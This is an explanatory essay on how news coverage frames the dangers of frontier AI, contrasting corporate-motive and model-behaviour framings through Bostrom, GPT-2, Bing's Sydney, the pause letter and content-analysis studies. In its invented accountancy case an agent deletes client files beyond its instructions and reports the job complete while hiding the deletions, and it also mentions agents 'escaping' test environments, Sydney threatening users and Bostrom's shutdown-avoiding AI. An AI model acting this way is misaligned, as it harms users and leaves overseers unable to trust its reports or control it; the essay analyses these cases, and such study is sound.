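# How the news frames the dangers of frontier AI: company motives or model behaviour

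## What are the two framings, and what does a news frame do?

News coverage and public debate explain the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in two main ways. In the corporate-motive framing, the danger, or the talk of it, comes from developers' pursuit of profit and power. In the model-behaviour framing, the danger comes from what AI systems do, such as deceiving the people who test them, resisting correction or exceeding their instructions. People can use either framing whether or not they think the danger is real, which causes much of the confusion in the debate.

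Serazio (2026) recounts in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026 with a post that went viral. Coxon wrote that the people who build AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation*, a Big Technology newsletter article published in the following weeks, only two opinions were getting attention: that AI has a good chance of killing us all, or that such warnings are just marketing for the AI companies.

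Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the companies that build them. Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks* defines general-purpose models as those that can perform a wide range of tasks in different contexts. An AI agent is a model that takes a series of actions with software tools, such as running code or moving files, instead of only answering questions. Misalignment is a mismatch between what a model does and what its developers or users intended. An existential risk, the kind Coxon had in mind, is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

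### How a frame works

*Operationalizing Framing to Support Multiperspective Recommendations of Opinion Pieces* (2021) reports that researchers most often adopt the definition of framing from Entman's *Framing* (1993). Entman says that a writer frames a subject by selecting "some aspects of a perceived reality" and making them more salient than the rest, so that the text promotes a particular reading of the subject. Salient means noticeable, meaningful or memorable. A writer can make a fact salient by placing it high in the story, repeating it, or tying it to a symbol that readers already know.

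Frames, in Entman's sense, define a problem (what someone or something is doing, and with what harms and benefits), diagnose its cause, judge that cause morally, and suggest a remedy. A text need not contain all four functions. His example is the cold war frame in American foreign news, in which the problem was a civil war abroad, the cause was communist rebels, the judgement was "atheistic aggression", and the remedy was American support for the other side. *Shaping the Future of Generative AI for Black Communities* (2026) uses this scheme to sort media discussion of generative AI and finds five recurring remedies: expanding access to the technology, resisting it, regulating it, reforming it, and working out ways to limit its harm.

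A frame's omissions matter as much as what it includes. Entman illustrates this with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. They worded the same choice in two ways, one mentioning only the lives saved and the other only the deaths. When they said the first programme would save 200 people for certain, 72 percent chose it over a gamble with a one-third chance of saving everyone. When they described the same certain outcome as 400 deaths, only 22 percent chose it.

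News frames rarely differ in wording alone. The definitions of a frame that Druckman (2001) compares range from subtle changes in how a choice is worded to a whole story line that gives meaning to events. Scheufele and Tewksbury (2007), in *Framing, Agenda Setting, and Priming*, warn against the broader definitions. They argue that a study comparing a story about financial risks with one about social consequences measures the effect of different content, and that "framing" then covers nearly all persuasion. The warning applies to AI coverage because "the company lied for money" and "the model disobeyed" are different factual claims, whereas Kahneman and Tversky's two wordings described the same outcome. Entman's broader definition is still the useful one here, but people who discuss framing tend to forget that the claims inside such a frame can be checked and that some will turn out false.

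Scheufele and Tewksbury also separate framing from agenda-setting, the link between how much the media emphasize an issue and how important audiences think it is. They describe the difference as "whether we think about an issue and how we think about it". A month of front pages about AI may put the subject on people's minds, however the articles present it. Framing works by connecting one idea to another. In Scheufele and Tewksbury's example, a news story suggests judging a tax by its effect on unemployment. A story about AI might similarly suggest judging a safety warning by who profits from it. The agenda-setting researcher Maxwell McCombs rejects the separation and treats framing as a second level of agenda-setting, which makes aspects of an issue salient, while the first level makes the issue itself salient.

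Scheufele and Tewksbury add that a frame will fail if it relies on an idea that readers do not have in memory and the story does not supply. This probably favours the framing based on company motives, because most people already have the idea of a company that misleads the public for profit. Far fewer have the idea of misalignment, so a reporter who wants to use it must explain it or borrow a more familiar idea, such as a disobedient servant or a robot from a film.

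### Single events and wider conditions

In *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991), the political scientist Shanto Iyengar asked whom viewers hold responsible after they watch the news, and distinguished episodic from thematic frames. An episodic story shows an issue through a specific event or one person's case, while a thematic story gives background, trends and often statistics. FrameWorks Institute's *Episodic vs. Thematic Stories* (2017) compares the two to a telephoto and a wide-angle lens, and cites Iyengar's finding that most coverage of public issues is episodic.

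In the experiments for *How Citizens Think about National Issues*, residents of Suffolk County, New York, filled in questionnaires before and after watching videotapes about poverty, racial inequality, crime or terrorism. The study separated responsibility for causing a problem from responsibility for treating it, which correspond to the second and fourth of Entman's functions. Iyengar concluded that thematic stories lead viewers to hold society and government responsible, while episodic stories lead them to hold individuals responsible. For example, after a report on one poor person, viewers tend to blame the poor. In *Framing Responsibility for Political Issues*, Iyengar (1996) argued from this that television's reliance on single cases hides the connection between national problems and what leaders do or fail to do.

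The finding is weaker than its fame suggests. Springer and Harwood (2014), in *The Influence of Episodic and Thematic Frames on Policy and Group Attitudes*, point out that the poverty results ran in the predicted direction without reaching statistical significance. Their own experiment, with 197 students, partly supported the idea. Students who read about one retiree who wanted to abolish Social Security, the American state pension, agreed with that position more than students who read a statistical article arguing for it. A stronger belief in individual responsibility explained the difference only when the retiree was a wealthy former chief executive, not when he was an ordinary man with memory problems. This is hard to interpret because the students rated the two men as equally typical of older people.

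We can only guess whether any of this applies to AI. The issues in Iyengar's book were crime, terrorism, poverty, unemployment, racial inequality and the Iran-Contra affair, and the individuals who could be blamed for them were all human. A report on one AI incident is episodic, but the "individual" in it could be the agent, the engineer who set it up or the chief executive who sold it. The two framings of AI danger also don't correspond to Iyengar's two types. A reporter can write a thematic story about model behaviour, using failure rates from thousands of tests, or an episodic story about corporate motives, based on one remark to investors.

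### The corporate-motive framing

The corporate-motive framing contains two opposing charges against AI companies. The exaggeration charge is that they overstate the danger of AI because they gain by doing so, while the recklessness charge is that they create real danger for the same reason.

In *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026), the Canadian technology critic Paris Marx accuses AI companies of exaggerating the danger. Marx compares the fear of a superintelligence that turns on its creators to the plot of a science fiction film, and the essay's subtitle presents tales of "rogue" agents as a way to get press and impress investors. But the essay also quotes Coxon accusing OpenAI and Anthropic of recklessness. Coxon wrote that the companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

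Both men accuse the companies, but they draw opposite conclusions from the profit motive. When a firm warns that its product might kill everyone, someone who thinks the companies exaggerate will see that motive as a reason to believe the warning less, while someone who thinks they are reckless will see it as a reason to worry more, because a firm in a race has cause to skip precautions. The remedies conflict as well. In Mint's *AI doomsaying*, an opinion column that ties the warnings to the companies' coming stock market listings, the writer asks whether the industry's calls for government restraint are themselves a manipulation. Someone who thinks the companies reckless would want that restraint to be tougher than anything they propose.

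Many writers make a milder version of the exaggeration charge, which leaves open whether the danger is real. In *KI-Horrorwarnungen sind die ideale Werbung für Techriesen*, written for the German broadcaster n-tv, Lohner (2026) argues that the warnings are likely to benefit the developers whichever risk is real. Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, thinks that real risk and a sales pitch are "not mutually exclusive", and that the pitch may be unintended. Marx doubts one danger but asserts another, naming environmental damage by the companies as the greater threat in his subtitle.

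The milder versions are logically sound. If a speaker profits from a claim, that is a reason to look for better evidence, but it doesn't determine whether the claim is true. SMC Spain's *Artificial intelligence, its ‘superpowers’ and the doomsday narrative* (2026) covers a briefing in which three AI experts discussed what evidence supports the warnings and, separately, whether financial interests lie behind them.

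### The model-behaviour framing

Stories about what AI systems do also come in two kinds. Some describe the system as a product with an engineering fault, and say it did something wrong because someone specified, trained or installed it badly. Others describe it as a machine with aims of its own, and say it acted to achieve them.

Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, found this contrast in the wider discussion of AI. They analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts and held 57 interviews with AI professionals in 2021 and 2023. One of the three main debates they identify concerns the "mind" of an AI system, with frames that range from a passive tool to a humanlike "digital mind". Their interviewees also struggled to say who is responsible when AI does harm. The most common answer was the data. Some named the developers, and others thought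 responsibility was spread across so many people that nobody held it. One described an ethics committee at a large international organisation that ended in stalemate, with members frustrated that they could not make AI a moral agent. The interviews predate today's AI agents, which act with much less supervision, so responsibility has probably become harder to assign.

According to Big Technology, the fear behind the own-aims framing is that something smarter than humans could come to see people as an obstacle to its goals. Everyday headlines carry a smaller version of this idea. The Mint column mentions reports of agents that "escaped" a test environment, and newspapers that printed the agents' messages to show "sinister" intent.

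Critics of this telling say that it mistakes a technical term for a psychological one. Engineers call a system autonomous when it operates without step-by-step human control. As *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (2019) relates, the scholars Johnson and Verdicchio worry that the public hears in this a claim about free will and self-interest, and that talk of "the system" hides the human choices that went into it. The objection is fair, though it does not dispose of the matter. An agent can pursue a target persistently, and in ways its developers did not foresee, without having any inner life. Misalignment covers that case too, and it sits awkwardly between the two tellings: the behaviour is a fault by the developer's standards, and "it was trying to reach its target" may still be the best short prediction of what the agent will do next. (Whether wording of this kind takes blame off the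 developer is a further question.)

### One invented incident, told four ways

The following case is invented. A small accountancy firm rents an AI agent and tells it to free up space on a shared drive without touching client records. Overnight the agent deletes 4,000 client files, then reports that the job is complete without mentioning the deletions. A permission setting had left the client folder open to the agent. The developer had cut testing from six weeks to two so it could release the agent before a rival released its own. The developer is also about to sell shares to the public, and the next day its chief executive says that AI agents are becoming more powerful than anyone is ready for.

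| Telling | Problem | Cause | Moral judgement | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate motive: exaggeration | A company turns a botched clean-up into publicity for the power of its product | It wants to impress investors before the share sale | The chief executive is misleading the public | Discount the warning and ask for independent evidence |
| Corporate motive: recklessness | A company sold an agent that can destroy its customers' records | It cut testing to beat a rival | Managers gambled with other people's property | Require testing by law, make the company liable, slow the releases |
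| Model behaviour: engineering fault | A product deleted files that it should have kept | A permission setting left the folder open | Someone was careless, and nobody meant harm | Correct the setting, keep backups, issue an update |
| Model behaviour: aims of its own | An agent defied an order and concealed it | It put its own goal above its user's | The agent is deceitful, and the company is a victim along with the customer | Restrain such agents, or stop building them until someone can control them |

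Each row fits the facts but depends on keeping some of them in the background. The closing message that left out the deletions does little to support the exaggeration account. The own-aims account is most persuasive when the permission setting and the missing four weeks of tests are not mentioned.

The table also shows that whether people focus on companies or models is a poor guide to whether they think AI is dangerous. In the exaggeration and engineering-fault tellings the incident is minor, while in the recklessness and own-aims tellings it is a sign of worse to come. The last two combine easily into a story close to Coxon's position, in which a company in a hurry releases a system it cannot control. A reporter could quote one critic who calls the developer a fraud and another who calls it reckless, consider the article balanced, and never ask what the agent did. Entman saw the same pattern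 in American coverage before the 1991 Gulf War, which focused on whether to go to war immediately or try sanctions first and hardly mentioned negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait.

Evidence could settle some of the disagreement. Engineers could run the agent again with the folder locked and see whether it looks for a way around the lock. They could repeat the original task a few hundred times and count how often the closing message leaves out the deletions, or give the agent the full six weeks of tests and see whether the fault shows up. These runs would not show why the chief executive spoke as he did, and his reasons would not change the results.

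## How did the two framings develop before 2025?

The model-behaviour framing reached a wide public first. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what would happen if machines became more intelligent than humans in nearly every field. He argued that a highly capable system could have a goal nobody would endorse, and that almost any goal would give it a reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. In his best-known example, an AI with the goal of making paperclips turns everything within reach into paperclips, including people. Bostrom also discussed rival projects that skimp on safety to win a race, but the danger he described did not depend on corporate greed, because a careful public laboratory that gave its system the wrong goal would face the same outcome.

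Famous people brought fears about advanced AI into the news. In August 2014, Elon Musk recommended Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". That December, the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". A well-known rebuttal came in 2015 from the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who thought the fear was premature and compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Accusing Bostrom or Hawking of profiting from the fear would have made little sense, because neither had an AI product to sell.

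That soon changed, because some of the people who took the warning seriously went on to build the technology. In a February 2015 blog post, Sam Altman praised Bostrom's book and called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He and Musk helped found OpenAI that December. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, an essay by an open critic of AI-risk groups, quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong. Habryka claimed that the book strongly influenced Musk and that the forum's ideas influenced OpenAI's founding team. He was boasting about his community's reach, so he may have overstated it.

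### GPT-2 and "too dangerous to release"

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then a nonprofit, announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would publish only a much smaller version because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and produce abuse and spam. It called the decision an experiment, said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work.

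The words "too dangerous" come from news headlines, not from that post. The Independent published Cockburn's (2019) report under the headline *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators*. Wired used nearly the same phrase, and the Guardian told readers in a headline to brace for "the robot apocalypse". Cockburn's article was more accurate than its headline. It explained the fear of misuse and mentioned that the showpiece sample, a story about English-speaking unicorns, reportedly took ten attempts. But the headlines presented the tool itself as the danger, rather than the people who might misuse it.

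Many researchers blamed OpenAI for this. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, reported a day later that academics who work on language were largely negative, and that some saw no reason for withholding the model except media hype. KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) set out the full theory that OpenAI knew reporters would give more space to a story about dangerous AI, so it withheld the model to get that coverage and raise the perceived value of its safety work. By March 2019, critics had therefore accused OpenAI in print of exaggerating the danger, although the alleged gain was recognition and not yet sales.

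There was some evidence that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger of GPT-2 for publicity. The Next Web reported that OpenAI had briefed selected journalists under embargo, an agreement to hold a story until a set time. It also quoted the researcher Matt Gardner, who knew of no researcher who had seen the large model. "Yes, they intentionally blew it up," he wrote. Half of OpenAI's email to journalists was about GPT-2 and half was about the ethics of releasing such models in general, so it was easy to mistake the general worry for a finding about this model. But embargoes are routine, and a laboratory that sincerely wanted a public debate would also have contacted the press.

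The machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton wrote in a blog post that both sides might be partly right. He found it plausible that the fake articles had alarmed OpenAI's staff, but he also thought the laboratory had a habit of using its blog to promote immature work. His main objection was that GPT-2 was ordinary research that dozens of other groups could soon match, so withholding it achieved nothing. A reader who directed a communication research centre at Northwestern University replied that results that bored specialists stunned everyone else. Reactions also differed by profession. A writer for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recalled that people in AI policy mostly welcomed the attempt to set norms for publishing risky work, even if GPT-2 itself was not especially risky.

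OpenAI then released the model in stages, with larger versions in May and August and the full one in November. In its August update, OpenAI reported that more than five groups had already replicated GPT-2. It also described a Cornell study in which 72 percent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83 percent for real New York Times articles. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". By then the magazine was describing OpenAI as a for-profit company.

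With the final release, OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but conceded that it could not know of every threat. Its partners at the Middlebury Institute had shown that someone could adapt GPT-2 to write extremist propaganda. Neither finding is much evidence of why OpenAI had held the model back. The Verge's headline that November, reproduced in Slashdot's *OpenAI Has Published the Text-Generating AI it Said Was Too Dangerous*, nonetheless attributed the newspapers' phrase to OpenAI. Columnists were still doing so in 2026, for example in The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, which cites GPT-2 as an early case of selling through fear.

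### A word for critics who spread the hype

Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, coined "criti-hype", the best-known term associated with the exaggeration charge, in *You're Doing It Wrong* (2021), an essay on the blogging site Medium. The term describes criticism that accepts inflated claims about a technology and repeats them as warnings. Vinsel wrote that such critics behave as if they "take press releases from startups and cover them with hellscapes". One of his targets was *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 documentary about social media's power to manipulate its users.

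Vinsel was mainly criticising academics and journalists, whom he accused of giving companies free publicity while believing they were opposing them. The companies' own warnings were a side issue. The writer Cory Doctorow took up the idea the same year and applied it to Facebook's owner, Meta. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* summarises Doctorow's argument that critics who say Meta can control minds are repeating the claim about its advertising that most impresses its investors. Vinsel kept his attention on scholars, complaining in 2024 that critical researchers chase hyped new technologies that few people use yet and that cause little actual harm, according to the National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is*.

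The term "criti-hype" came to be applied to AI executives when they began issuing warnings of their own. On a podcast page introducing Vinsel, Vice links the term to fears of an AI that fires nuclear weapons, and says that people talk this way "when they're selling something". In this version, the company both promotes the technology and warns about it. This is a stronger claim than Vinsel's because it needs evidence of what the executives believe or intend, whereas his argument worked even if everyone involved was sincere.

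### Sydney

On 7 February 2023, Microsoft introduced a new version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot that used OpenAI's technology. Odd conversations soon appeared online. TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That’s No Laughing Matter* recounts how a German student, Marvin von Hagen, got the chatbot to reveal its internal code name, Sydney, and what looked like its instructions. *Is Bing too belligerent?*, by the Associated Press reporter O’Brien, described replies that insulted users' looks or compared them to Hitler. By 14 February, the word "unhinged" had appeared in a business press headline, Pringle's (2023) *Microsoft’s ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting ‘unhinged’ and argumentative, some users say*.

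That evening Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, talked to the chatbot for two hours. It declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. In his column of 16 February, he wrote that the exchange had left him "deeply unsettled" and "even frightened". *Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT and the new Bing* (Mollman, 2023) repeated those words in Fortune. Roose admitted that he had pushed the system out of its comfort zone, and he knew that it was predicting words. But the front-page headline, "Bing's Chatbot Drew Me In and Creeped Me Out", described the chatbot as acting on him. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, later called the column one of the most-read stories in the newspaper's history, according to Freethink.

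Other coverage came closer to portraying a machine with its own aims. The host of a podcast from The Ringer (2023) compared the new chatbots to "the discovery of an alien intelligence" and called them liars. TIME's subheading described Bing's conduct as "a sign of worse to come".

Microsoft described an engineering fault. *The new Bing & Edge*, which the company's Bing team posted the night before the column appeared, said that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model, and that it sometimes mirrored the user's tone. The post said this mirroring took "a lot of prompting", so most people would never see it. Scott told Roose that such problems "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Both statements attributed part of the cause to the user. In March, Sean McGregor of the AI Incident Database also emphasised the user's part in the conversation. In *How to Understand Large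 Language Models through Improv*, McGregor (2023) reread Roose's chat log as improvised theatre, in which a performer builds on whatever a partner offers.

The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan challenged Microsoft's account by pointing out that ChatGPT used similar technology but was much less likely to insult people. He told the Associated Press, in a report that NBC DFW carried, that it was "disingenuous" to treat the failures as a matter of tone, and "utterly bizarre" that Microsoft had removed the guardrails. In WHYY's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’*, he acknowledged that a company that tries to anticipate every interaction may take so long that a competitor undercuts it.

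This was the recklessness charge, and TIME put a version of it on its cover that same week. The newsletter Everyday AI reproduced a post by Billy Perrigo, one of the story's two reporters, who wrote that big technology companies had once held back their most powerful AI for safety reasons and were now releasing it because "a new arms race is on". The exaggeration charge does not fit the episode, because the warnings came from users and reporters while the company tried to play down the problem.

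Microsoft then limited the length of conversations, and the strangest reports stopped for a while. GeekWire worried that such stories, including its own, concentrated on edge cases and ignored a product that 71 percent of users had rated favourably. But a year later Fortune (2024) reported that Microsoft's Copilot, the chatbot's successor, had told a user who claimed to have post-traumatic stress disorder, "I don't care if you live or die."

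### The pause letter and its critics

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Later that month the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. The signatories included Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The letter combined both framings. It warned of "powerful digital minds" that not even their creators could reliably control and blamed the laboratories for an "out-of-control race" to build them.

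The first source the letter cited for AI's "profound risks" was *Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. Its listed authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, published a reply on 31 March. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but objected to "fearmongering and AI hype" about imagined digital minds. They wrote that the harms of AI "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". They named worker exploitation, data theft, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands, and wanted rules on transparency and labour.

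The reply shows that the same people can make both charges against companies. Gebru and her co-authors thought that talk of digital minds exaggerated what the systems were and that the companies were doing serious damage anyway. The reply also marks the public start of a long argument about whether extinction talk distracts from present harms. It works less well as an accusation of salesmanship, because the letter's organisers were campaigners, many of its signatories were academics, and a six-month pause would have cost the leading laboratories money. Altman did not sign. The accusation fit Musk better, because the press reported in April that he had set up his own AI company.

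No leading laboratory paused. Serazio observed in 2026 that the letter came before hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. The warnings did not scare investors away. It is harder to say whether they attracted any, since ChatGPT's success would have drawn money anyway.

### The executives take over the warning

On 16 May 2023 Altman testified to a US Senate subcommittee. He said that if the technology went wrong it could "go quite wrong", and he proposed a government agency to license the most capable systems. Senator Richard Blumenthal read out Altman's 2015 line about the threat to humanity's existence and suggested that Altman might have meant jobs. Altman's answer was about jobs. Another witness, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus, told the senators that Altman had not named his worst fear. Altman then said he most feared that the industry would cause "significant harm to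 the world".

Speakers at the hearing also questioned company motives. Senator John Kennedy asked Altman whether he made a lot of money, and Altman replied that he had no equity in OpenAI. Marcus warned of regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that govern them, and said that heavy requirements could shut out small competitors. Eight days later Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the AI law then being negotiated. He withdrew the remark within days, but critics could now cite it as an example of an executive resisting regulation in Europe after asking for it in Washington.

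The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement on 30 May saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited scientists in the field. Roose reported it for the New York Times under the headline "A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn". TIME's June cover read "THE END OF HUMANITY", with the letters A and I highlighted.

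In Entman's terms, the sentence defined a problem but left out the cause, the blame and nearly all of the remedy, which was probably why so many people could sign it. That left reporters to supply the rest, and the list of signatures gave them an obvious way to do it. Hinton had just left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers, but a headline about "industry leaders" drew attention to signatories whose companies were building the technology they warned about.

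From then on, readers could respond to any warning by asking why the speaker was still building the technology, and a single sentence from an executive could support either charge against the companies. Bostrom's and Hawking's warnings in 2014 had not created this problem, and Microsoft had avoided it in February 2023 by playing down the danger. By October, Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, was publicly accusing Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting regulatory capture. LeCun worked for a competitor that favoured open release of its models, so readers could question his motives too.

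The suspicion was easier to sustain because some of the same people were involved. Amodei and Jack Clark, who had both signed OpenAI's GPT-2 post in 2019, had since left to co-found Anthropic.

### The OpenAI board crisis

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. The board controlled the nonprofit that controlled the company, and its legal duty was to OpenAI's mission of developing AI for the benefit of humanity, not to investors. Because the board gave so little explanation, reporters explained the dismissal themselves, in two ways.

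In the safety story, directors who feared the technology had tried to stop a chief executive who was moving too fast. The Atlantic described a company divided between people who wanted to sell products quickly and people who feared what they were building. On 22 November Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that before the dismissal researchers had written to the board about a discovery they thought could threaten humanity. The discovery was connected with a project called Q*. The report added a mysterious system to the model-behaviour framing, but it did not establish that the letter had caused the dismissal.

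The other story was a struggle for power. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had invested billions in the company, and Altman returned within five days with a mostly new board. The New York Times reported that he had earlier clashed with one of the directors, Helen Toner, over a paper she had co-written that compared OpenAI's caution unfavourably with Anthropic's. This quarrel could fit either story, because it concerned both safety and control of the company's reputation.

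Later evidence favours the power struggle, or at least a breakdown of trust. Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for part of that week, said that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. A law firm that OpenAI's new board hired to review the affair found in March 2024 that worries about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal, though the board published only a summary of the review. But Toner said in May 2024 that Altman had given the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, so on her account the dispute over his candour also involved safety.

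That same month Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, resigned and publicly complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He also wrote that building machines smarter than humans was inherently dangerous. He joined Anthropic, a competitor, within two weeks.

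## What does news coverage of AI danger emphasise, and who gets quoted?

We can learn more about what an ordinary article on AI contained from content analysis than from the stories people remember, such as Sydney, the pause letter and the OpenAI board crisis. Researchers collect articles by a fixed rule, sort their contents into categories, and count how often each category appears.

This section draws on five recent studies. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) counted the harms from AI that news outlets in 27 countries reported. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same three researchers, compared coverage in six countries, and in left-leaning and right-leaning US outlets. *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) recorded who speaks in Swiss,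 German, British and American newspapers and which frames they use. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) studied three leading US dailies. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) compared the lessons drawn in articles from four world regions.

| Study | Articles | Period | Who or what did the coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zai and colleagues | 1,588 from eight newspapers, half of them tabloids | November 2020 to November 2022 | Eleven people, and separately software |
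| Vicsek and colleagues | 208 from the New York Times, Washington Post and Wall Street Journal | July 2021 to June 2022 | Three people |
| Allaham and colleagues, 27 countries | 16,312 that report a harm, out of 42,853 | January 2022 to October 2024 | GPT-4o, checked against 1,060 hand-labelled harms |
| Allaham and colleagues, six countries | 12,385 that report a harm, out of 31,252 | January 2022 to October 2024 | GPT-4o, checked against 300 hand-labelled harms |
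| Piper and Pearman | 8,924 from twelve outlets | January 2022 to September 2024 | GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, with human ratings for 100 articles |

The first two samples end before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022. None of the five covers news after October 2024, so they can't show how reporters handled the AI agent incidents of 2026. The two studies by Allaham and colleagues shouldn't count as independent results because, in the larger sample, the articles from the six countries add up to exactly 31,252, the size of the smaller sample.

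### How much of the coverage concerns catastrophe?

Existential harms made up little of the news coverage of AI danger, at least up to late 2024. For their 27-country study, Allaham and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, write one sentence for each AI harm an article reported, then sort the resulting 47,731 harms into categories. The existential category covers human extinction, the collapse of civilisation, loss of control over AI systems, and misalignment. Harms in this category appeared in 7.2 percent of the articles that reported any harm. Societal harms, such as lost jobs and political deception, appeared in 50.6 percent, and legal and rights harms, such as privacy violations and discrimination, in 32.9 percent. Environmental damage was the least common, at 1.9 percent.

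Measured against all 42,853 articles, the existential share is a little under 3 percent. Even that may be slightly high. In the hand-labelled sample GPT-4o found 95 percent of the existential harms, but a quarter of the harms it put in that category belonged elsewhere. (The prompt printed in the paper also gives the existential category the definition of another one, about unequal access to AI. If the model received that prompt, it must have relied mostly on the category's name.)

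Allaham and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence of the news giving in to doomsday talk. That is a fair conclusion about the volume of coverage, but a share of articles doesn't measure prominence, since a cover story counts the same as a paragraph near the end of a business report. An average over 34 months also hides weeks of heavier coverage, such as the one in May 2023 when the extinction statement came out.

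Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential harms more often than left-leaning ones, in 9.1 percent of their harm-reporting articles against 6.8 percent. In the six-country study, Allaham and colleagues used different categories, taken from an MIT repository of AI risks. In the US, 20 percent of harm-reporting articles fell into the category covering the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems.

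That number combines very different stories. Left-leaning outlets wrote about inadequate systems, such as a ChatGPT with crude, easily broken guardrails, while right-leaning outlets wrote about AI that might wipe out humanity or escape its control. This is close to the split between stories that treat model behaviour as an engineering fault and stories that treat it as the model pursuing its own aims, but the researchers only give examples of the split and don't count how often each side appears. The right-leaning group is also small, at roughly 460 articles.

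Before ChatGPT, reporters were much more likely to write that AI worked badly than that it might run out of control. Vicsek and colleagues found that 53 percent of articles in the three US dailies mentioned shortcomings of AI, while 9 percent mentioned unforeseen or runaway risks. Only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence, and only five of the 208 articles mentioned mass job losses. The word "superintelligence" rarely appeared, and writers who used it were usually complaining about hype.

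### How often does coverage blame the companies?

None of the five studies gives the share of articles that name AI companies or their pursuit of profit as the cause of danger. A few of the studies' categories come close, but they suggest different conclusions.

Vicsek and colleagues recorded concerns about power, regulation and oversight in 27 percent of articles, three times the figure for runaway risk. The 27-country study by Allaham and colleagues found the reverse. Its nearest category, the concentration of power and resources in a few companies or governments, made up 1 percent of all harms, against 3.5 percent for existential ones. The results differ partly because Allaham and colleagues had a separate category for governance, at 6 percent, which includes harm done by regulation itself. GPT-4o also found only 27 percent of the concentration-of-power cases that the researchers had labelled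 by hand. In the hand-labelled sample the gap was smaller, with 22 such harms against 38 existential ones.

A more basic problem is that the researchers' prompt told GPT-4o to list only harms relevant to the AI system in the article, and defined a harm as a result of that system or its use. From an article about the invented accountancy firm's lost files, the model would probably have listed "an AI agent deleted client records". It would have left out the developer's decision to cut testing, however much space the reporter gave it. The low count for companies is therefore partly a result of the method.

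In the six-country study, accusations that AI companies are reckless may be counted within a much broader category. MIT's repository groups races between developers, which push them to release unsafe systems, with inequality and environmental damage. This category was the largest in the US sample, at 37.3 percent of articles that reported harms. Allaham and colleagues published totals only for the broad categories, so their figures don't show how many of these articles accused a company of cutting corners.

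Some of the blame concerned politics rather than money. Right-leaning US outlets complained that AI models recommended left-wing newspapers and that Google's Gemini had portrayed the American founding fathers as people of colour. The Gemini story falls under "discrimination and toxicity", a category that accounted for 36 percent of harm-reporting articles in right-leaning outlets and 25 percent in left-leaning ones. The left-leaning articles covered issues such as mortgage algorithms that reject applicants of colour. A regular reader of the right-leaning outlets could easily come to distrust AI companies without ever seeing them accused of exaggeration or recklessness.

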